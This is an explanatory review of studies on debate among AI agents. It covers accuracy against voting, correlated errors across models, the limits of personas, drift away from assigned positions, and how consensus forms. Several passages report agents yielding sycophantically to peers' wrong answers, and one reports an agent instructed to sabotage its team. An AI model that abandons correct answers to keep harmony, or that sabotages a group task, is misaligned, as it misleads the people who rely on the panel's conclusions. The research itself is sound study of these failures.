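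Accuracy fell most, from 40% to 28% on exam questions, in a group with one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents. For groups of three GPT-4o-mini agents, it changed by less than one percentage point on every test. Each figure comes from five runs of only 100 questions, so chance could explain the smaller changes, but not the overall pattern on common-sense questions.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debate with two control conditions. Ten copies of a model answered each question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine answers and short extracts from the reasoning behind them. In the first control, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. In the second, it saw only its own previous answer. A vote decided the result each time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

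| Questions | Model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard arithmetic problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Hard arithmetic problems | Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Hard arithmetic problems | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Hard exam questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Hard exam questions | Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
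| Hard exam questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Qwen's accuracy on the arithmetic problems more than doubled after debate, as the first two columns show. But Qwen did about as well by revising its answers alone, and better still after reading reasoning about different problems. Some of that unrelated reasoning may still have contained useful methods. Debate was significantly worse than the best alternative for Qwen and Ministral on both tests, while the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

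Debate also used 2 to 3.5 times as much text as self-correction, mostly because each agent had to read the responses of nine others. The groups often failed to choose the right answer even when one of their members had it. On the exam questions, at least one of the ten Ministral agents had the right answer 81% of the time, but the vote after the debate was right only 62% of the time.

This is strong evidence against unguided discussion among copies of a small model, but weaker evidence about carefully designed procedures. The agents had no roles or tools, and each saw at most about 100 words of another agent's reasoning, a limit that may have cut off the step that would have exposed a mistake.

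### Where agents gained from one another

The agents in these studies all had the same information, so they had little new information to exchange. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a different document. Their system, MADAM-RAG, answers questions from documents that contradict one another. For example, if a user asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document may give 1963, another 1956, and a third 1998. The first date is correct for the basketball player and the second for a professor with the same name, but the third is false.

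In MADAM-RAG, each agent first answers from its own document. An aggregator then combines the answers and explains its reasoning. The agents read this summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. The final response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false ones.

The baseline was a single agent that read all the documents at once. With Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than the Qwen in the earlier tests, MADAM-RAG raised the score from 38.5% to 57.7% on questions whose documents contained false information, and from 41.2% to 52.7% on questions with several correct answers. On a harder test that combined ambiguity, false information and irrelevant text, the score rose from 20.6% to 26.4%. MADAM-RAG also improved the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini on all three tests.

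Discussion seems to explain only a small part of MADAM-RAG's improvement. With Llama on the false-information test, the aggregator added 19 points and the extra rounds of discussion added 5.3. Having agents read documents separately also helped preserve less common answers. When one correct answer appeared in three documents and another in only one, a single agent that read everything tended to drop the second, while MADAM-RAG was more likely to keep both.

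The multi-agent system also used more computation, since several agents worked over several rounds while the baseline read the documents only once. Wang and colleagues therefore make a better case for dividing the evidence among agents than for having the agents argue about it.

Agents can also differ because they run on different models. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in answers written by GPT-4. Different models often made different mistakes. Always choosing the correct model when the two disagreed could have avoided 18% to 77% of the better model's mistakes.

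The researchers compared three kinds of debate. In competitive debate, the agents defended opposite verdicts and tried to persuade a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, they tried to agree. In collaborative debate, they had to quote their evidence exactly, look for weaknesses in their own claims and accept the other agent's correct points. The researchers scored performance from 0 to 100, giving more credit for catching real errors than for avoiding false alarms.

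GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone, averaged over ten runs. With Llama 3.1 70B as its partner, it scored 83.5 in collaborative debate, 82.1 in consensus-seeking debate and 62.1 in competitive debate. Collaborative debate also beat a vote between the two models, and it beat repeated sampling from either model when both methods used about the same amount of text. The advantage disappeared with a weaker partner. When GPT-4o-mini worked with Mistral Small, which scored 62.4 alone, the pair scored 79.4.

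The poor result for competitive debate is a warning for anyone designing a panel like the one on rent control, which also assigns agents to opposite sides. In this test, one agent always had to defend a false verdict, and Chen and colleagues found that agents in competitive debates misread the requirements and overstated their case. But the judge ran on the same model as one of the debaters, and its failure to recognize bad arguments may explain part of the poor result. Advocates might also have less need to invent arguments on a question where both sides have a reasonable case.

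Further evidence comes from forecasting, where the answers aren't yet known when the agents discuss the questions. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that discussion improved the accuracy of groups of different models by about 4%, measured by log loss, which penalizes a forecaster for giving a low probability to what happens. That is about the same as raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 61% to 62%. Groups of identical models gained nothing, and the gain for mixed groups was statistically significant only when all the agents had the same information.

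That last result seems to conflict with the success of MADAM-RAG, where each agent had different information. A possible explanation is that agents in the forecasting study had little to gain from sharing the additional information they were given, since it did not improve forecasts even for agents working alone.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, report gains on a wider range of tasks. They adapted a procedure from experiments with people and used models from three families. The tasks were estimating quantities from images, reviewing machine-learning papers, detecting hidden malicious behavior by an AI agent, and forecasting sports results. Discussion reduced the group's error more than pooling independent answers did, and the models' individual judgments also improved after discussion. Like the forecasting study, this one suggests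 that differences between the models were an important reason for the gains.

### What separates gains from losses

The clearest pattern is that argument helps when agents have something to learn from one another. Copies of one model arguing from the same information were usually no more accurate than a vote, while agents with different models or different documents were often more accurate than the alternatives. This should concern designers, because most of the systems that Motger and colleagues reviewed ran all their agents on one model.

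Debate between different models doesn't always beat a single model answering alone. Zhang and colleagues modified Du and colleagues' debate method so that each response came at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The average score over nine tests was 76.7%, compared with 74.3% when all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% when they all ran on Llama. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same tests with a single step-by-step answer, so mixing the models recovered most, though not all, of the accuracy it lost in debate.

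Weaker agents made stronger ones less accurate in several of Wynn and colleagues' groups and in Chen and colleagues' tests. A designer who wants variety should therefore choose models that are about equally good but make different mistakes. Finding them takes some testing beforehand, and the best choice may differ by subject.

Debate probably also helps more when agents can check a correct answer more easily than they can find it. An agent that has miscalculated can follow another agent's working and find its own mistake. Agents have less to check when they disagree over whether fun feels like pleasure or laughter. This would explain why Wynn and colleagues found more gains in mathematics than in common sense. But Choi and colleagues found large losses in simple arithmetic, so agents don't always check answers even when checking is easy.

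The agents' instructions also affect accuracy, though the evidence comes mainly from Chen and colleagues. Asking agents to quote evidence and look for their own mistakes worked better than asking them to win or to agree. Giving more weight to confident agents is riskier. Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in all of their tests, and debate made the agents' stated confidence a poorer guide to which agent was right.

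*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate and voting in open models with the same computing budget. Debate did slightly better on average, but it helped on some questions and did harm on many others. The first votes could show where a debate would be safe, but not where it would be useful.

Most of the detailed comparisons used small models or models from 2024, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model may be better at recognizing a sound argument, an ability the urn model leaves out. It may also have less to learn from its partners, because it makes fewer mistakes. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' results are encouraging, but neither the gains nor the losses in older models will necessarily carry over.

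### From test questions to contested ones

Voting beats debate on many tests, but a vote cannot replace a written account of a contested question. It is fairer to compare a panel of agents with a single model that drafts, criticizes and revises its own account, using the same documents and the same amount of computation.

The test results are most relevant to the factual parts of a dispute, such as whether two studies of a reading program used the same data, which an agent can check. MADAM-RAG suits this kind of work because each agent could read one study closely and report what it found. Its scoring is also unusual, in that an answer gets credit only if it keeps every valid position. But the researchers created the false statements in its tests by replacing correct names and other details, and detecting those is easier than weighing two studies that were done honestly with different methods.

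The tests provide much less evidence about questions of judgment. One of Choi and colleagues' seven sets of questions asked which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Scores ranged from 44% to 54% across single agents, votes and debates, so no method did much better than chance. Debate scored slightly higher than voting when the agents used Llama, but predicting what people prefer is a different task from explaining fairly why they disagree.

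Choi and colleagues also tried debate on a writing task, summarizing news articles. The summaries' scores barely changed over three rounds. Those scores measured how many words and phrases a summary shared with a reference text, so a slanted sentence or an omitted objection might not lower them.

Forecasts come closer to the factual side of a contested question, because informed people can disagree about them and events later show who was more accurate. Researchers could test a panel on rent control, for example, by asking the agents to predict, before and after they argue, how many apartments a city with a new rent-control law will add over the next two years. Comparing both predictions with the actual number would show whether the argument had improved the agents' understanding of housing supply.

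## Do differently prompted copies of one model really disagree?

If five agents on a rent-control panel run on the same model and all predict that a new law will reduce the supply of apartments, their agreement may be closer to one prediction repeated five times. A reader may still treat it as five separate opinions.

### Why independence matters

Suppose that several agents estimate how much the supply will fall, and that each is as likely to guess too high as too low. The variance of one agent's estimate, s², is its average squared error. The correlation between two agents' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If n agents are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average is:

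s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

As the number of agents grows, the term (1 − r)/n shrinks because errors peculiar to one agent tend to cancel out, but the standalone r term stays the same because averaging can't cancel an error that all the agents share.

With five agents, the variance of the average is 0.2s² if r is 0 and 0.68s² if r is 0.6. When r is 0.6, adding more agents never brings the variance below 0.6s². If one agent is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of five independent agents is typically off by about 4.5 points, and the average of five agents with a correlation of 0.6 by about 8.2. With the same correlation, the average of a thousand agents would still typically be off by about 7.7 points.

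The same formula shows how many independent agents a panel is worth:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Five agents with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones.

The formula leaves out any constant bias. If a model always overestimates the fall in supply by 5 points, the average of its copies will too. Persona prompts might offset the bias by shifting agents' estimates in opposite directions, but the average would then depend on the size of each shift.

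Independence matters most when readers count agreement as evidence. Advocates can also help by finding different arguments, even if they would make the same mistakes in judging them. A panel could do well on independence and badly on the range of its arguments, or the reverse, so it makes sense to measure both.

### Different models, same mistakes

Even models from rival companies often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

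Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%.

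*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

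Keeping only the best model from each company left seven models, which were worth 1.9 independent models. Having all nine reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. But the nine models were also worth only about two independent models on a separate test of choosing the better of two chatbot responses.

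Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave a similar task to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose the right response 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. With accuracy that high, their agreement is still a good sign that an answer is right, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

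### One model in several roles

Copies of one model have even more in common, and giving them different personas doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three GPT-5.5 agents decide whether a set of documents supported a claim. A skeptic looked for flaws, an advocate defended the claim, and a domain expert checked the details. Over 1,950 examples, their errors correlated at 0.52 between the skeptic and the advocate, 0.65 between the skeptic and the expert, and 0.86 between the advocate and the expert. By the formula, the three agents were worth about 1.3 independent agents.

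The skeptic's role made a difference on some tests. Its errors correlated with the advocate's at only 0.38 on scientific claims and 0.29 on one set of claims from Wikipedia. But two votes decided the verdict, so the advocate and the expert could outvote the skeptic even when it had found something they had missed.

Ji also tried to improve the panel by rewriting the prompts. On a final test of 120 claims, the panel got 49 wrong with the original prompts and with all seven alternatives. The best rewrite mainly made the agents more likely to commit to a verdict.

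Personas have a clearer effect on the opinions a model expresses. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, put 100 open-ended questions to seven models and measured the variety of opinions in their answers. A one-sentence persona, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced most of the increase in variety. Adding age, race, gender and location did not consistently increase variety further, and it reduced variety in some models. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

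Detailed biographies added much less variety when the agents talked to one another. Agents that had biographies and answered alone expressed 46% more kinds of opinion than a model with no persona. In group discussions, the same biographies added only 15%. Irrelevant or implausible opinions could also raise the scores on Yao's measures, so even these gains may overstate how much a reader would learn.

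Adding more personas may not solve the problem. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on personality questions, moral reasoning and self-introductions. The models' answers fell into clusters instead of spreading across the whole range as people's did, and sampling more personas did not fix this. The models that followed individual personas most faithfully produced the most polarized groups.

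Varied personas don't reliably improve results either. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that groups with more varied personas performed no better than groups with similar ones. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), a study of how people perceive urban scenes, five runs of a model with no persona did at least as well as 1,200 agents with 24 different profiles, though the two conditions also differed in other ways.

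### Which arguments go missing?

A panel can't weigh an argument that none of its agents raises. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by five models from different companies with essays by human commentators in 195 New York Times debates. It counted an argument as unique if no other essay in the same group made a substantially similar one. Within a debate, 65.3% of the commentators' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

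One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the habits that prevent disease but give up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine commentators made a similar argument. Others wrote about how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures or the search for the sacred in purification rituals.

When the researchers asked for varied essays, the models produced many more unique arguments, but each model still covered only 50% to 55% of the commentators' distinct main arguments. Together, the five models covered 73.9%. They covered nearly all the arguments that several commentators had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one had made.

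The researchers also tried something close to a persona prompt. They gave each model a commentator's main argument, tone and short biography, and asked it to write that person's essay. To see whether the reasons varied as well as the conclusions, they looked at 16 debates in which people and models had argued for the same thing. Among the commentators' supporting arguments, 41.0% were unique. The average was 18.4% when one model wrote for different commentators, and 9.1% when models received only the question. The personas made the models' arguments more varied, but still much less varied than the commentators' own.

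The comparison may overstate how varied people's arguments are, because the newspaper's editors had invited the commentators and probably wanted them to differ. A random group of readers might have repeated one another more. A unique argument is also not necessarily a good one. But the commentators were more likely to support their arguments with a specific case or proposal, while the models tended toward general claims such as "research indicates", which are harder to check than specific cases.

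A synthesizer may also drop an unusual argument that only one advocate found. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, and all of them tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones. A synthesizer might have the same preference.

### Agents that abandon their side

Early models also had trouble holding an assigned position. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Their main tests used GPT-3.5. Some agents had a Republican's life story and others had a Democrat's. A third kind had only the instruction "You are an American", to reveal the model's own leaning. During the debate, each agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10.

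On every topic except immigration, the American agent leaned toward the Democratic view, and the Republican agent moved substantially toward it. On immigration, where the model had no clear leaning, the partisan agents moved toward the middle.

The partisans drifted even when the American agent was absent, so its arguments can't fully explain the drift. Pairs of Republican agents also became more moderate, whereas people who discuss politics with like-minded people often become more extreme. The researchers then trained another model, Mistral 7B, to give more Republican answers. The agents kept their life stories, but their ratings shifted to match the new leaning. This is strong evidence that the underlying model caused the drift.

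The agents in Qian's more recent experiment rarely changed their answers, but they had chosen those answers themselves, so they had no assigned view to drift away from.

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) tested assigned roles with newer models. They ran 40 sessions in which agents drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each session, one model played every role, including an idealist, a libertarian and a pragmatist. In half of the sessions, it also played the Hegemon, an authoritarian who was supposed to oppose the others.

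Two of the six model families could not sustain that role. The Hegemons played by Mistral and Elephant Alpha voted for every provision in every session. They made cooperative opening proposals before seeing anyone else's, so group pressure was not the cause. The Hegemon played by Z-AI's model voted against 94% of provisions. Even so, the researchers detected no effect of including a Hegemon on which subjects the constitutions covered. The sessions used majority voting, so a lone opponent could not block any provision.

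The choice of model had a much larger effect. Each model family wrote distinctive constitutions. For example, Z-AI's model devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS devoted 12%. A reader who saw only one constitution could easily mistake one model's habits for the outcome of a debate among six or seven characters.

The debates changed the constitutions, but only modestly. Ricaud and Galushko measured this by having a separate model write one draft from the opening proposals and another from the discussion that followed. Clauses about non-discrimination rose from 4.2% to 6.9% of the total, and clauses about transparency fell from 14.3% to 11.5%. The debates did not make the clauses more original.

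One role was much more influential than the others. The digital-rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses the researchers could trace to an opening proposal, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. The researchers attribute this to speaking order, because the expert went first in all 40 sessions. But the expert could also consult its own collection of documents, which the other regular debaters could not, so the study can't show which advantage mattered more.

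### Assigned and sincere dissent

Research on people also gives reason to doubt assigned opposition. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate. Other people came up with more and better ideas in response to the sincere dissenters.

Later experiments help explain when disagreement is useful. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had different information, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever succeeded. Groups whose members started with different preferences did better, even when nobody initially favored the right candidate. Their disagreement probably gave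 them a reason to keep talking and share what they knew.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) offers some support for assigning someone to be devil's advocate. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. In groups whose members had already disagreed, a devil's advocate made the group less likely to persist with a losing choice. The role seems to have helped people use a disagreement they already had, rather than substituting for one.

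Real disagreement doesn't always help, either. According to *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, which combines data from 78 articles, four decades of research on disagreement over company strategy had produced inconsistent findings.

These results may not transfer directly to AI. People may discount a devil's advocate because they know the person is playing a role, and an agent that reads only the argument might not. Still, a designer can get closer to sincere dissent by asking several models for their own answers first and then giving each position to a model that already favors it. If every model gives the same answer, the panel will still need an assigned advocate for the other side, and the account should tell the reader that no model took that side without being told to.

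### What different models and sources add

A designer can make agents more independent by running them on different models, giving them different documents, or having each search for its own. An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose that 30% of the variance in an agent's estimate comes from its model, 30% from the documents it reads and 40% from chance. Five copies of one model that read the same documents share the first two sources of variance, so their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The table assumes for now that errors from different models are unrelated, and that errors from different documents are too.

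| Panel of five agents | Correlation | Variance of the average | Worth in independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, same documents | 0.6 | 0.68s² | 1.5 |
| One model, different documents | 0.3 | 0.44s² | 2.3 |
| Different models, same documents | 0.3 | 0.44s² | 2.3 |
| Different models, different documents | 0 | 0.20s² | 5 |

Real models are far from independent, but some combinations are better than others. In Hossain and colleagues' test, six leading models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones. Adding five small models with downloadable weights raised this to 3.8, because the small models' errors were nearly unrelated to those of the leading ones. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, where the leading models had little advantage,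 the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

Giving agents different documents can provide information that no combination of models has. Some of the Colombian law questions that nearly every model missed depended on a document that the researchers had not supplied, or on a court ruling from after the models' training. Another model would probably have failed too, but an agent with the missing document or ruling could have answered. MADAM-RAG is still the best evidence for dividing documents among agents, although its agents didn't have to find the documents themselves.

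Separate searches are less certain to help, because two copies of one model might write similar queries and find the same pages. Ji suggests giving agents different evidence but does not test it. If separate searches removed only half of the error the agents share through their documents, the correlation in the one-model panel would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, and the panel would be worth 1.8 independent agents instead of 1.5.

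Shared training data may limit all three remedies. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so different models may share misconceptions, interpret a study in the same way and look for the same kinds of evidence. If, in the example, two-thirds of the error from the models and half of the error from the documents were common to all five agents, their errors would have a correlation of 0.35 even with different models and different documents, and the panel would be worth about 2.1 independent agents.

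The constitutions may show a shared blind spot. The agents wrote rules about consent to modification in 35 of the 40 sessions, but no clause in any session addressed whether an agent's consent would still count after the modification had turned it into a different agent. All six model families missed this question, though the debates may have been too short for the agents to raise it.

The reply is plausible, but nobody has shown that training data is the main cause. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors remained correlated after adjusting for how hard the questions were for small models, and they did not identify the reason. The reply also applies less to new documents than to new models. Last month's building permits can't be in any model's training data, so an agent that reads them may learn something the other agents could not have known. The documents still need checking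 for a common origin, because they may draw on the same data, as the two reading-program studies did.

Designers can test how independent their agents are. Kohli recommends calculating a panel's value, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with trusted answers to find shared errors. For example, the agents on a rent-control panel could first estimate the effects of older housing laws whose results are known. For disputes over values, which have no trusted answers, a designer could collect tenants' and landlords' comments from public hearings and count how many of their arguments the agents had found without seeing the comments.

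## Why do agents settle on false compromises?

Suppose both advocates on a rent-control panel end up predicting a 6% fall in the supply of apartments. One may have shown the other a study it had missed, or one may have given in without being persuaded. The figure is the same either way, so readers can't judge how reliable it is without knowing how the agents reached it.

### When agreement is justified

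*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) considers an ideal case in which two people start with the same probabilities, receive different information and update correctly. It proves that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can achieve this by telling each other their probabilities.

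In Aumann's example, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, the first puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. Once they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2.

Exchanging figures is different from averaging them, though the two look the same here. If both had tossed heads, both would have started at 2/3, and exchanging figures would have moved them to 3/4, because each would have learned about the other's toss even though they already agreed.

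A figure alone may not show how much evidence is behind it. Someone who gets three heads in four tosses also arrives at 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other had, neither can tell how much weight to give the other's figure. By Aumann's theorem, they will still agree eventually if they keep exchanging revised figures. Agents can reach agreement faster by exchanging the studies themselves.

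Even so, an opinion without an argument can be a good reason to change one's mind. Econlib quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who call another person's opinion a "powerful summary" of everything that person knows. So an agent that adopts a peer's answer is not always being sycophantic, especially if the peer has read documents the agent hasn't. The peer's opinion is much weaker evidence if the peer is a copy of the same model with the same documents.

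The theorem concerns probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect agreement about whether present tenants matter more than newcomers. It also doesn't guarantee that the agreed probability is right. Copies of one model may come closer than any two people to sharing starting assumptions, but if one of those assumptions is wrong, the copies can agree on a wrong answer even when their reasoning is perfect.

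Real agents can also agree without learning anything. One can yield to another, or they can average their positions, follow a bias they shared from the start, or choose wording so vague that nobody objects.

### Yielding to another agent

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. A sycophantic debater drops a correct answer to match a peer's wrong one, and a sycophantic judge endorses an answer because it is polished or confident.

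The researchers had two or three agents debate exam and common-sense questions for five rounds, using Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked at debates in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, and counted a debate as a failure unless every agent ended up right. Without a judge, 55% to 86% of two-agent debates failed. With three agents, the range was 27% to 52%.

These figures overstate false agreement, because they include debates that ended with the agents still disagreeing. The results for judges are easier to interpret. When two agents disagreed and one was right, a judge that had to choose between their answers chose the wrong one in 36% to 46% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

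To find out whether agents were reasoning or copying, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read the debates and score each agent from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for a pure echo. On the common-sense questions, agents abandoned correct answers more often in setups with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of that correlation is built in, because the instructions told GPT-5 mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others, and agents that abandon a correct answer have often done that.

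Agreement that rises without a gain in accuracy is a clearer sign of yielding. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test on hard exam questions, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen agents gave the same answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after each had revised alone, but the debating agents' vote was less accurate. On the arithmetic problems, reading fewer peers' answers made little difference. Agents went along with the most common answer 73.4% of the time when they read nine peers' answers and 69.4% of the time when they read only two.

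Within a single debate, the sign is a change of answer that comes with no new fact and no admission of a particular error.

Training on people's rankings of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) may encourage false compromises, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) found that pressure from other agents could turn correct answers into wrong ones at rates of 44% to 98%. It also compared models that had only learned to predict text with tuned versions of the same models, using four model families and three kinds of pressure. The untuned version gave way at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In one of those 10, tuning cut Qwen's rate from 92.0% to 37.9%.

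### Helpful and harmful changes of mind

An agent that yields may be giving up a wrong answer as well as a right one, so a fair test has to count both kinds of change. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model answer exam questions and then debate for three rounds. They call it a collapse when the majority goes from right to wrong, and a correction when it goes from wrong to right. The table shows their results for one model, GLM-4.6, on 200 questions.

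| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before debate | 146 | 6 |
| Wrong before debate | 5 | 43 |

The debates made six correct answers wrong and corrected five others, so accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. How often agents change their answers is no better a guide to the harm debate does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers at almost the same rate, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet only 2.2%.

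Li and colleagues counted 251 collapses and 804 corrections across 6,525 debates among open models, mostly small ones. This is a better result than most earlier tests of debate among copies found. But some of the benefit comes from answering again. In a follow-up test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, debate added 81 correct answers over 2,000 questions, while agents that revised without reading one another's work added 55.

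### Averaging

When agents average their positions, none of them has to give up its own completely. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by their usefulness to a crew stranded on the moon, a task psychologists use with people. One agent in each team, the expert, received NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the teams' errors were 79% larger than those the expert made alone. The errors were 82% larger in other runs, where the researchers told the team which agent was the expert, so not knowing whom to trust was evidently not the main problem.

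In one transcript, the agents discuss where to rank a portable heater, and an agent without NASA's information is willing to put it seventh. The expert refuses to move it up, because the crew will be on the sunlit side of the moon and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent replies that the expert has raised valid points and proposes eighth place as a compromise, but in the published excerpt it doesn't address either of the expert's reasons.

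Gemini 3.0 Pro classified the remarks in 30 such discussions for each of three tasks, and two people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of its labels. The more compromises the other agents proposed, the further their team fell behind the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on a task about choosing a student president. Teams that deferred to the expert did better. On the remaining task, about surviving a fire at sea, the patterns were in the same direction but were not significant. Teams of eight did worse than teams of two.

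These teams used small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams drawn from a wider range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on five sets of difficult questions. They report that the teams fell 6% to 41% short of an imaginary team that always picks a correct agent if it has one. The teams scored 0.5 to 10.5 points lower than the best single model. When the researchers told the teams which agent had the most expertise on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of the five sets. A real panel would rarely have such precise advice, but the result shows that newer agents can make some use of it.

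A designer can detect averaging by comparing agents' first and final estimates over many questions. Agents that average always end up between their first estimates, while agents that pool independent evidence sometimes end up outside that range, as the two people who both tossed heads did.

Averaging does make a team harder to sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team did only slightly worse. If agents always deferred to whoever seemed to be the expert, a persuasive saboteur could do more damage.

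### A bias that all the agents share

Sometimes the agents all lean the same way from the start, so nobody has to yield or split the difference. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses the physics of magnets to explain how discussion can turn a slight lean into near-unanimity. Each atom in a magnet tends to line up with its neighbors, while heat jostles it out of line. In a debate, the other agents are the neighbors, and the randomness in a model's choice of words is the heat. Developers adjust that randomness with a setting called temperature.

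Suppose that a panel must decide whether Jane or John should manage a project, and nothing in the question favors either. Let m be the balance of opinion, which is 1 if every agent chooses John, −1 if every agent chooses Jane, and 0 if they are evenly split. Two things affect an agent's next answer. One is its own lean toward John, b. The other is the balance of opinion among its peers, multiplied by the strength of conformity, K. Both b and K are measured relative to the temperature, so more randomness makes both smaller. If the agents are identical and read all the answers, the expected balance in the next round is:

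next m = tanh(K × m + b)

The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones toward 1 or −1, so the balance can never go beyond unanimity.

In the first round, the agents have not seen one another's answers, so only their own lean counts. With b = 0.1, the balance is tanh(0.1), or about 0.10, which means that 55% choose John. If conformity is strong, with K = 2, the balance in the second round is:

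tanh(2 × 0.10 + 0.1) = tanh(0.30) ≈ 0.29

Now 65% choose John, and this larger majority has more influence in the next round. The table gives the percentage who choose John when conformity is weak and when it is strong.

| Round | Weak conformity (K = 0.5) | Strong conformity (K = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 | 59% | 80% |
| 4 | 59% | 93% |
| 5 | 59% | 97% |
| Eventually | 60% | 98% |

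The tipping point is K = 1. When opinion is almost evenly split, conformity multiplies any imbalance by about K in each round, so a slight majority grows if K is above 1. If K is below 1, the majority would fade without the agents' own lean to sustain it. The figures in the table are averages for a large group. In a panel of five or ten agents, the change around the tipping point is more gradual, and an unusual first round can even tip the group toward Jane.

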